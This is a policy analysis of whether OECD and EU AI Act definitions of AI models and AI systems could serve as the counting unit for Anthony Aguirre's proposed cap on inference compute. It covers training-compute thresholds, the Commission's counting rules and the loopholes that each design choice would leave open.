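# AI models and AI systems in EU and OECD definitions, and whether they could anchor a cap on inference compute

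## The proposed cap and the legal definitions of AI model and AI system

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI may compute while it is running. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Training comes earlier, when developers build the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Engineers measure the amount of computation in both activities in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. They measure the speed of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

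To enforce a cap on inference compute, an inspector has to know which computation to add up before comparing the total with the cap. A company can run one model on thousands of chips for millions of customers, or combine several models into one product. The counting unit is the thing whose computation goes into a single total.

A cap on inference compute could use terms that official texts already define. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has defined "AI system" since 2019. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses a close variant of that definition and adds a separate category, the "general-purpose AI model". No published proposal appears to tie an inference cap to these terms, so any judgement of how well they would work rests on a reading of the texts.

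### Aguirre's limits on training and inference

*Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, makes a proposal with specific numbers. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) only for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. He describes superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI, in which systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups far larger and more effective than any group of humans. He does not think anyone could control such systems.

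In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes limiting computing power. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI are scarce and expensive, and an auditor can count the operations they perform. He therefore wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any AI model output, and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation during inference. Both are starting values that governments could adjust. Hardware running at the inference limit would take 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to perform as many operations as the first limit allows.

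Aguirre intends the limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he concedes that they would do less against AGI. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and only a quite low cap would prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on strict liability and licensing for AGI. He also expects the caps to become outdated. As chips get faster, the caps will apply to ever smaller clusters, and better algorithms may call for a lower limit or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

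Enforcement would rely on the hardware. A chip can store a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster, and it can require a new licence after a set amount of computation. In Aguirre's example in the essay's *Appendixes*, the United States first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and imposes extra verification on high-speed clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the inference cap. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would later oversee both training and inference, and could lower or raise the limits.

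### Three wordings for what the cap limits

Aguirre asks for limits that are "as unambiguous as possible". His figures meet that standard better than his terms for what they limit. *Keep the Future Human* first applies the inference limit to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". Later in the same chapter, the list of key provisions applies it to the compute rate of "AI model outputs". The top tier of the risk table in the appendixes prohibits "any model" that exceeds either figure until countries agree to lift the cap.

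Suppose a firm runs one language model for ten thousand customers at once, and also sells an office assistant that combines this model with a search tool and a second, smaller model. A limit on any *model* plausibly covers everything the large model does for all ten thousand customers. A limit on an AI *system* of connected networks also covers the smaller model, but it could leave out customers whose sessions don't interact. A limit on *outputs* covers the computation used to produce each answer, wherever that computation takes place.

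The difference is partly loose drafting. Aguirre's appendix on compute accounting gives a technical definition of the rate for outputs, which suggests that outputs were his main concern. But the risk table still uses "model", and a legislator who turned the essay into a statute would have to choose a term. "AI system" has an established legal definition to borrow and "model" has something close to one, but "output" has no established definition.

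### The OECD definition and its revision

OECD countries began work on a definition in 2018. They decided early on to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because, as the OECD's *What is AI?* explains, a system is the more tangible and usable concept for policy. The first version appeared in the OECD's non-binding Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of May 2019. It describes a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It adds that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.

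Member countries approved new wording in November 2023. On 5 March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on it, with the stated aim of keeping the Recommendation relevant and technically sound.

The largest change concerns objectives, which countries now describe as "explicit or implicit" instead of "human-defined". As the OECD explains, an objective is explicit when a developer writes it directly into a program, such as one that plays a game. It is implicit when a driving system follows a rule to stop at red lights, which serves the aim of avoiding accidents, but its code does not state that aim. A language model trained to imitate human writing acquires whatever objectives are implicit in its training data, and its engineers may not know what they are. According to the memorandum, every system's objectives still originate with a human who began its development.

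Countries also added "content" to the list of outputs, which explicitly covers what generative AI produces, and changed "real" environments to "physical" ones. The definition now mentions "adaptiveness after deployment" alongside autonomy, because some systems continue to change in use. For example, a speech recogniser adapts to a person's voice, and a music recommender adapts to a listener's taste. The OECD considers this highly significant for regulation because later adaptation can invalidate a safety assurance that was sound at deployment.

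A smaller edit bears on what counts as one system. In the old text, AI systems "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD dropped this phrase because readers could take it to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time. In the new text, *different* AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The drafters clarified the distinction between one system and many where it affected autonomy, but had no reason to go further and define where one system ends and the next begins.

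### How a model relates to a system

In the memorandum, an AI model is a core component of an AI system, the part that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Developers typically build a system from one or more models, and they may use the same model in several systems.

The memorandum also separates building from use. In the build phase, developers derive a model from data, rules or code, and its parameters change. After deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed while the system takes in new inputs, such as a user's prompt, and returns outputs. The two phases can overlap, since a deployer may fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower data) during operation, and developers run unfinished models to evaluate them.

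In ordinary technical use, "inference" means the step from input to output, mostly after deployment, and an inference cap uses the word in that sense. Under the OECD definition, an AI system "infers" how to generate outputs, and the OECD states that this phrase also covers the build phase, in which developers derive a model from data. If someone took "infers" in the definition to mean the activity that the cap limits, the cap would cover training as well.

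The concept of an AI model is less settled than that of an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It counts 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model", including related terms and some double counting. It traces most of the official definitions to the OECD, and the OECD's own to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

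According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD has changed what it means by "model" twice. In the expert-group paper behind the 2019 definition, a model represented how the system's surroundings work, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. A 2022 classification framework merged the two into the "AI model". The 2024 memorandum then used "model" in several senses: a component, a representation, or any function that maps inputs to outputs, including the policy by which a trained agent chooses its next action. The OECD acknowledges that the word is interpreted in different ways. Sun and colleagues think this ambiguity is tolerable in a non-binding text but troublesome in a law that gives model providers and system providers different duties. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model should consist of its trained parameters and architecture (the layout of the network),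 and a system should consist of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

That proposal would make the law clearer, but it exposes a problem for a cap. Parameters and architecture are stored in a file, and only the machines that run the file perform operations at some speed. A limit in FLOP/s on a "model" must therefore apply either to each running copy or to all running copies together, and the choice greatly changes the result. The OECD texts offer little help because they hardly mention hardware. Sun and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper described a system's operational logic without mentioning the physical machinery that carries it out. Russell and Norvig, by contrast, counted the computing device as part of the agent.

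### The AI Act's variant

The European Commission adapted the OECD's 2019 wording for its 2021 AI Act proposal. In March 2023 the European Parliament reached a political agreement on a definition that Biometric Update, in *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, described as effectively the OECD's. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD in turn took the EU's negotiations into account when it revised its text, and the final Act then converged on the revised text.

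The resulting definition is Article 3(1) of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its online AI Act Explorer. The table shows it alongside both OECD versions.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
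| What it does | Makes outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| What outputs influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| Autonomy | AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels" | Different systems "vary in their levels" | The system is "designed to operate with varying levels" |
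| Adaptiveness after deployment | Absent | Different systems vary in it | The system "may exhibit" it |

The EU's legislators adopted the OECD's 2023 wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but they kept the old phrase on autonomy that the OECD had just removed. The Act can therefore still be read as saying that one system moves between levels of autonomy, the reading that worried the OECD.

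They also merged the OECD's two sentences into one. The OECD's first sentence defines an AI system, and its second observes that such systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act's sentence describes a single system, which turns autonomy from an observation into a condition. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accordingly treat autonomy as the second element of the definition, after "machine-based". Adaptiveness is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" have it, so a chatbot whose parameters never change after release is still an AI system.

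"Machine-based" is the only element of the definition that concerns hardware. Under the guidelines, quantum computers qualify, and so would biological or organic systems, so long as they provide computational capacity. The element requires some computation but doesn't specify how much.

### General-purpose models and systems

The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" by itself. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider places it on the market, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The article mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels) as an included case but does not require it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping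 before they reach the market.

The EU AI Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. *Recital 97* distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems for the sake of legal certainty. Models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same test to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It expects an agent typically to count as an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface.

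ChatGPT in early 2023 illustrates the distinction, although it predates the Act. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, is a set of trained parameters that can translate, summarise or write code. Under the Act, GPT-3.5 alone would be a general-purpose AI model. GPT-3.5 together with OpenAI's web page and text box would be an AI system. It would also be a *general-purpose AI system*, which Article 3(66) defines as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes.

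The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. OpenAI would be the provider of both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A law firm that has its staff draft letters with ChatGPT is a deployer, but a student who chats with it at home is not.

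If a hotel chain builds a booking assistant on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, the chain becomes a *downstream provider* with its own AI system. An assistant that can only take bookings is probably not a general-purpose AI system, because Recital 100 of the EU AI Act reserves that label for systems that can serve a variety of purposes as a result of integrating the model. The same model would then be used in two AI systems from two providers, only one of them general-purpose.

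The legal objects also overlap. Under Recital 97, when a company sells a system built on its own model, the model also counts as being on the market, and the duties for models continue to apply alongside those for systems. Recital 100 adds that a general-purpose AI system can itself become part of another AI system. If a software firm embedded ChatGPT in an office suite, the same computation on OpenAI's chips would take place inside GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and the suite. This layering causes no problem for allocating duties, since each firm answers for its own layer. But a cap would have to count the operations toward some firm's total, and the Act does not settle which firm that should be.

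The compute counted toward a cap also depends on where the model ends within the product. Chatbots commonly run filters that screen prompts and answers, and a filter may itself be a neural network. On most readings, the filter's operations belong to the system but not to the main model, so they would count only toward a cap on the system.

The distinction between model and system has already mattered to regulators and courts. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, then allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures. The ban applied to the system, and the remedy did not address the model, where the disputed data may have stayed embedded. In a Chinese case over the companion app AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It held them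 at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Neither dispute was about computing speed, but both show that a rule aimed at either the model or the system can leave the other unaffected.

### How the model category entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems mostly according to their use. It had no category for general-purpose models, which fit badly into such a law because they have many uses. In the same year, researchers introduced the term "foundation model" for models that learn from massive amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The Council, which represents the member states, added "general purpose AI systems" to its version of the Act in December 2022. Parliament's version of June 2023 included duties for providers of foundation models. Negotiators settled on "general-purpose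 AI model" in the political deal of December 2023. The final text of 2024 defines that term in Article 3(63) and "general-purpose AI system" in Article 3(66).

The category was therefore added late, to address who should bear duties for a component used in thousands of other products. Sun and colleagues see the change as part of a wider shift in the field, from models that each perform one task to models that perform many.

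Legislators have amended the Act once since 2024, and they left the definitions in points 1, 63 and 66 of Article 3 unchanged. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made two changes to that article. It narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in point 14, because the old wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. It also added definitions of small and mid-sized companies as points 14a and 14b, so that lighter rules could extend to them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

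### Definitions of scope, without a rule for counting

The OECD and EU definitions both serve to decide whether or not something is covered by a particular text. The OECD says its definition sets out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its Recommendation. It adds in its explainer that the definition deliberately leaves liability and responsibility aside, and that those who apply it in a specific context may need additional criteria to narrow or tailor it. The definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act apply "for the purposes of this Regulation" and determine which products and companies fall under its rules.

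Applying a cap also requires counting AI models or systems, and a definition can identify something without settling how to count it. For example, a traffic code can define a vehicle well enough for a police officer to recognise one every time, but leave open whether a lorry and its trailer are one vehicle or two, which doesn't matter until someone charges a toll per vehicle.

The whole worldwide ChatGPT service meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). So does a separate installation for one corporate client, and arguably so does a single running copy with its own interface. Each is machine-based, has some autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The definition gives no basis for choosing which of these to count as the system. Models are also hard to count, because Recital 97 accepts that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models"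 but does not specify how much change makes a new one.

Neither definition includes a quantity of computation. Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation, the unit in which Aguirre states his limits. The Act uses that unit to set a threshold for training computation, but it gives no figure for operations per second.

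## The case for capping each general-purpose AI model

The EU AI Act uses floating-point operations to measure only general-purpose AI models. A cap on each model's inference could therefore use a unit that companies already count and report. Every such model on the EU market has a provider, so an inspector would have someone to question. A model would also count only once however many products contain it, as GPT-3.5 would if it were in both ChatGPT and the hotel chain's booking assistant.

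### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models that it classes as having *systemic risk*. This means a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. Under Article 51(1), a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, listed the presumption as still in force in September 2026.

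The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include training computation, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The number of users reflects how widely people use a model, but it does not measure how many operations that use requires. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) described the compute threshold as the most concrete way to identify a model with systemic risk.

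A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. This period can begin before training ends, because Article 52(1) also applies once the provider knows the model will cross the threshold. Providers can know this early because they allocate chips for a large run well in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they report it to two significant figures and describe their method. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

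A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it can't rely on its safety measures. Unless the challenge succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Only the Commission enforces these duties, and according to the guidelines it can impose fines from 2 August 2026. Legislators would have to enact a per-model inference cap, but an office already receives FLOP figures from model providers.

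### How the Commission counts and delimits a model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has no compute threshold, so the Commission added one in its guidelines. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can exceptionally qualify.

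An annex to the guidelines says that providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 training threshold, including some inference. If a developer has a model write a hundred training texts and keeps the best ten, the computation used to generate all hundred counts toward the new model's training, unless the texts are publicly accessible. Providers may leave out evaluations, safety tests and experiments that only taught their engineers something. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one.

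Providers can estimate a model's total training compute from their hardware, using the formula C = N · L · H · U. Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that peak used. They can also estimate the total from the model's design. For many large language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

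The guidelines also address when two models count as the same, which the Act's definitions leave open. The boundaries are unclear because developers constantly update, compress and merge models. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives it general abilities. It counts everything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model, even after release.

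The European Commission describes this as a rule "for now". It has not found a good way to identify which changes matter, and it chose a broad rule for legal certainty. A release with a new name may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier one, and an outsider may need unpublished technical details to find out.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. A company that can't learn or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet this criterion yet, but it expected the number to grow.

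### What a per-model inference cap would have to add

Dividing the total compute in the Commission's hardware formula by the duration gives a speed, N · H · U, which is the number of chips running the model multiplied by the speed each one achieves. In one example, the guidelines assume that an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, Aguirre's inference limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 200,000 chips.

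It would be harder to find all the chips. Developers train a model on machines that they own or rent, but copies of its weights (another word for its parameters) can run anywhere. The guidelines list many ways for a model to reach the market, including a programming interface, a cloud service, a public download, a mobile app and a copy on a customer's own servers. A per-model cap would have to add up all of them:

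*Inference rate of a model = the sum of N · H · U over every host that runs its weights, for every product and customer*

Large hosts already collect much of the data a cap would require. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that all four record the tokens in each request and limit each customer's use. OpenAI sets its limits for each customer organisation and each model. Anthropic's limits range from 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier to 4,000 in its fourth. A provider that can lower its customers' limits can also keep a model's total use under a cap, at least on its own machines.

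Someone would have to convert these records to FLOP/s before comparing them with a limit. The number of operations per token differs between models, so each host would need a conversion rate for every model it runs. An authority would then have to add up each model's compute across companies, because Anthropic's models run on Amazon's and Google's platforms as well as its own. It would also need an averaging period, since demand rises and falls during the day. A daily average would hide short bursts that a one-minute average would show.

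The law would also have to specify which operations count. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" in the Act instead of "floating-point operations". This matters for an inference cap because companies can run a trained model partly in integer arithmetic, which a cap on floating-point operations would miss. The cap would need a rule for synthetic training data too. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data toward the new model's training, but the older model that generates it is also performing inference. If the cap exempted this work, a developer could avoid the limit by describing ordinary inference as data generation.

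### Why the Act counts training and not inference

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why regulators chose training compute. Developers can estimate it when planning a run and know it before release. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also rises with cost, so using it directs regulation at the richest developers. Researchers have also found that models improve fairly predictably as training compute increases.

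Unlike training compute, a model's inference compute can't be known at release, because it depends on how heavily customers will use the model. A threshold based on inference would identify a risky model only after it had run at scale, which is too late for a rule that aims to have providers assess risks beforehand. A cap doesn't need a forecast because it limits use as it happens, so this reason for leaving inference out of Article 51 doesn't apply to a cap.

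Counting only training compute became less reliable once developers released reasoning models, which use extra inference to work through a problem before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), although its training compute would still be a tenth of the EU threshold.

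Ord's main caveat was that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference. He expected this to become less of an obstacle, because OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

Later work largely supports Ord's diagnosis. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, although they still recommend training thresholds for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), distillation weakens the link further because it can give small models much of a large model's performance. Ansari compared the Act's threshold with a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none ties any obligation to inference.

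This criticism supports some cap on inference, but it also makes 10^25 FLOP a poor trigger for one. If the cap covered only models above that threshold, Ord's model trained with 10^24 FLOP could run at any speed unless the Commission designated it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because regulators can evaluate only so many models, but that would widen the gap. A cap on every general-purpose model, with the 10^23 FLOP indicator as a guide, would close most of it.

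Ord also considered adding inference to the existing thresholds. He warned that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, whereas the current rules aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A per-model inference cap has the same problem, because it applies to a model but measures all use of it.

### Unrelated users in one total

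A per-model cap would add up the computation of all a model's users, so a model could reach its limit simply by being popular. Ten million people might use one model at the same time to draft letters and check homework, in sessions that exchange no information and each need little computation. Another model could devote the same amount of computation to one research problem for a single customer, which is much closer to the runaway that Aguirre fears.

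The Act's concept of systemic risk partly answers the question, since it includes risk from a model's reach. All copies of a model share the same parameters and therefore many of the same flaws. Whoever controls the machines could also redirect them from many small tasks to one large one. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run "millions" of copies of it.

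That potential is a good reason to monitor a model's total inference, but it doesn't help legislators choose a limit. A cap high enough for a popular chatbot would also let someone use the same amount of computation for a single project, and lowering it enough to restrain that project would also restrict everyday uses such as writing letters and helping with homework.

### New models as new allowances

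If every model has its own allowance, a provider near the limit has a reason to create another model. Renaming or fine-tuning the existing one wouldn't be enough, because the Commission treats everything that a provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model. But the provider could repeat the run with the same design and data to get a near-identical model that is legally new.

A company could double its inference allowance by training a second model, and the training would cost little compared with the gain. A model running at Aguirre's inference limit performs 10^25 operations in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, so a company that can afford to operate at that speed could afford a second training run of 10^25 FLOP. The allowance would stay doubled for as long as both models were in use.

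An independent company might achieve the same result by modifying the original with just over a third as much computation, equivalent to a little more than nine hours at the limit. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission presents the one-third rule as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models from a provider's obligations. Becoming a provider now brings only duties, so companies have reason to stay below one third. Under a cap, it would also bring a new allowance, which would give them a reason to exceed that threshold.

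The Commission could resist some of these attempts. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could still ask whether the modification significantly changed the model. Its guidelines also treat work that another firm does on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. Neither rule would stop a provider from repeating its own pre-training run. Legislators could count all of a provider's models together, but the cap would then apply to the company rather than to each model.

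### Copies that the provider does not run

The Act identifies a provider even when that provider has no control over the model's use. A company that uploads weights to a public repository remains the provider after others download them, though it can't see how fast they run their copies or shut those copies down. The makers of most fine-tuned versions don't become providers, so inference on those versions would presumably count toward the original model too, and other people's use could push it over the cap.

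Providers would struggle to prevent this through a licence. Under the guidelines, a licence with restrictions triggered by the number of users doesn't qualify as free and open-source, and a limit on computing speed appears to be a similar restriction. A provider that added such a limit would probably lose the exemptions from documentation duties that the Act grants to open models without systemic risk.

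A model can also have a different provider in the EU than elsewhere. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another firm brings the model there inside its own product, that firm becomes the model's provider. The firm may know only how its own customers use the model, while the same weights run elsewhere under the original developer's name.

Placing the duty on hosts would be more practical because they control the machines. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to keep records and help enforce AI rules, and notes that a system focused on the largest of these companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned. Few private owners have enough chips to approach Aguirre's limit alone, but a per-model cap depends on the combined total, and nobody has measured how much thousands of small installations could add.

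### Using the category outside the EU

Aguirre's limits are meant for every country that hosts AI systems, but the OECD Recommendation has no legal category for general-purpose AI models. A country that relied on the OECD's text would have to create one or copy Article 3(63).

The article alone would not give that country a way to count models. The 10^23 indicator, the rule on pre-training runs and the one-third rule all come from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can revise or withdraw them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Countries that wanted the same cap would need to agree on those rules too, and on what to do when the Commission changes them.

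CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, criticises the Act's reliance on single compute thresholds as a significant departure from its original technology-neutral design. That criticism applies to any limit in FLOP/s, whether on a model, a system or a data centre, so it doesn't count against capping models in particular.

### Groups that combine several models

A software company might have a hundred AI agents plan, write and test code together. The planners could run on one developer's model, the coders on another's and the testers on an open-weight model. A per-model cap would split the group's computation among three totals, each of which would also include other customers' use. If other customers used little, the group could use up to three times the cap, or up to four times if it added a fourth model.

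The cap would still restrain each part, and a group that needs the best models may have only a few to choose from. But the providers of those models have no reason to know that the agents are working together. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that even one agent built on another firm's model creates two regulated objects, which may have different providers. The company that assembled the hundred agents knows how they work together, but a cap on models would place no duty on it.

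## The case for capping each AI system as its provider defines it

A cap on each AI system could bind a company that assembles a hundred agents from several developers' models. If the whole group counts as one system, the company that puts it into service under its own name is its provider, and the cap covers the inference compute of every agent, whichever model it runs on. This would hold even if the company used the group only in-house. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that "putting into service" under the Act includes supplying a system for one's own use.

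Keep the Future Human also uses the word "system" when it first introduces the inference limit. Treaty negotiators could start from the definition of "AI system" that OECD countries and the EU already largely share. China is outside the OECD, so that definition isn't universal, but "general-purpose AI model" has no comparable international standing.

A system cap would also cover AI that a cap on general-purpose models leaves out. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *Zooming in on AI* that the Act has no specific rules for models that aren't general-purpose. A company could train a very large model solely to design proteins, and a cap on general-purpose models would not limit how fast the company ran it. With a user interface, that model would be part of an AI system, so a system cap would apply. Aguirre worries mainly about general AI, so this gap may matter less to him than to other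 supporters of a cap.

A language model alone only turns text into text. It acts through the rest of the system, such as a search tool, a program that runs the code it writes, or a memory that keeps notes between sessions. Schnurr lists external tools, new data sources, revised instructions and agent scaffolding (software that has a model plan, act and check its work in a loop) among the changes that can alter a system's risks while the model stays the same. Scaffolding matters especially for a cap because it can turn one user request into thousands of model calls. An inspector who looked only at the model would see those calls but not that they all served the same request.

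Enforcement could also build on existing law. Each system has a provider, and providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. The office can now carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty payments. One authority could therefore ask OpenAI about the computation in both ChatGPT and the models behind it.

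### How the Act tells one system from another

The Act has no rule for counting systems, but it requires companies to work out who is responsible for each system, based on what it is for, whose name is on it and how much someone has changed it.

Article 3(12) defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider states this purpose in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it.

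Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has put the software through a conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it reaches the market. The retailer's personnel department later adds performance reviews and attendance records so that the software can also assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the assessed purpose. A substantially modified system counts as a new AI system and needs a new assessment under Article 43(4) and Recital 128.

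The retailer would also become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, lists three ways in which a distributor, deployer or other third party takes over a provider's obligations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
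- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

In each case the original company stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but it remains responsible for the copies it supplies to everyone else. Two different companies can therefore be responsible for nearly identical software running on the same chips.

Less drastic changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Schnurr doesn't think the Act clearly settles any of these cases. Much depends on what the vendor foresaw in its initial assessment, so vendors can choose strategically how broadly to write it. Under a cap, that choice would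 also influence when a product became a new system with a new allowance.

Substantial modification also determines only whether today's system is still the one that the provider assessed last year. But a limit in FLOP/s applies at a particular moment, so an inspector has to know whether two things running at that moment are one system or two.

Most chatbots fall outside the test because it compares a changed system with its conformity assessment, and only systems classed as high-risk have one. Schnurr stresses that general-purpose and agentic systems lack this baseline. Even for high-risk systems, the rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

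The amended Act deals with copies in one place, the grace period for high-risk systems that reach the market before those dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, if one unit is lawfully on the market in time, other units of the same type and model also benefit. A cap could borrow that approach and add up the compute used by all units of a type. Otherwise, a provider could claim a new allowance each time it installed the same product.

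### General-purpose systems with broadly stated purposes

Users decide what to use ChatGPT for, so its intended purpose is hard to identify. The Commission addressed such systems in its draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and envisaged use unambiguously. If they intend it for several contexts, they should describe those too.

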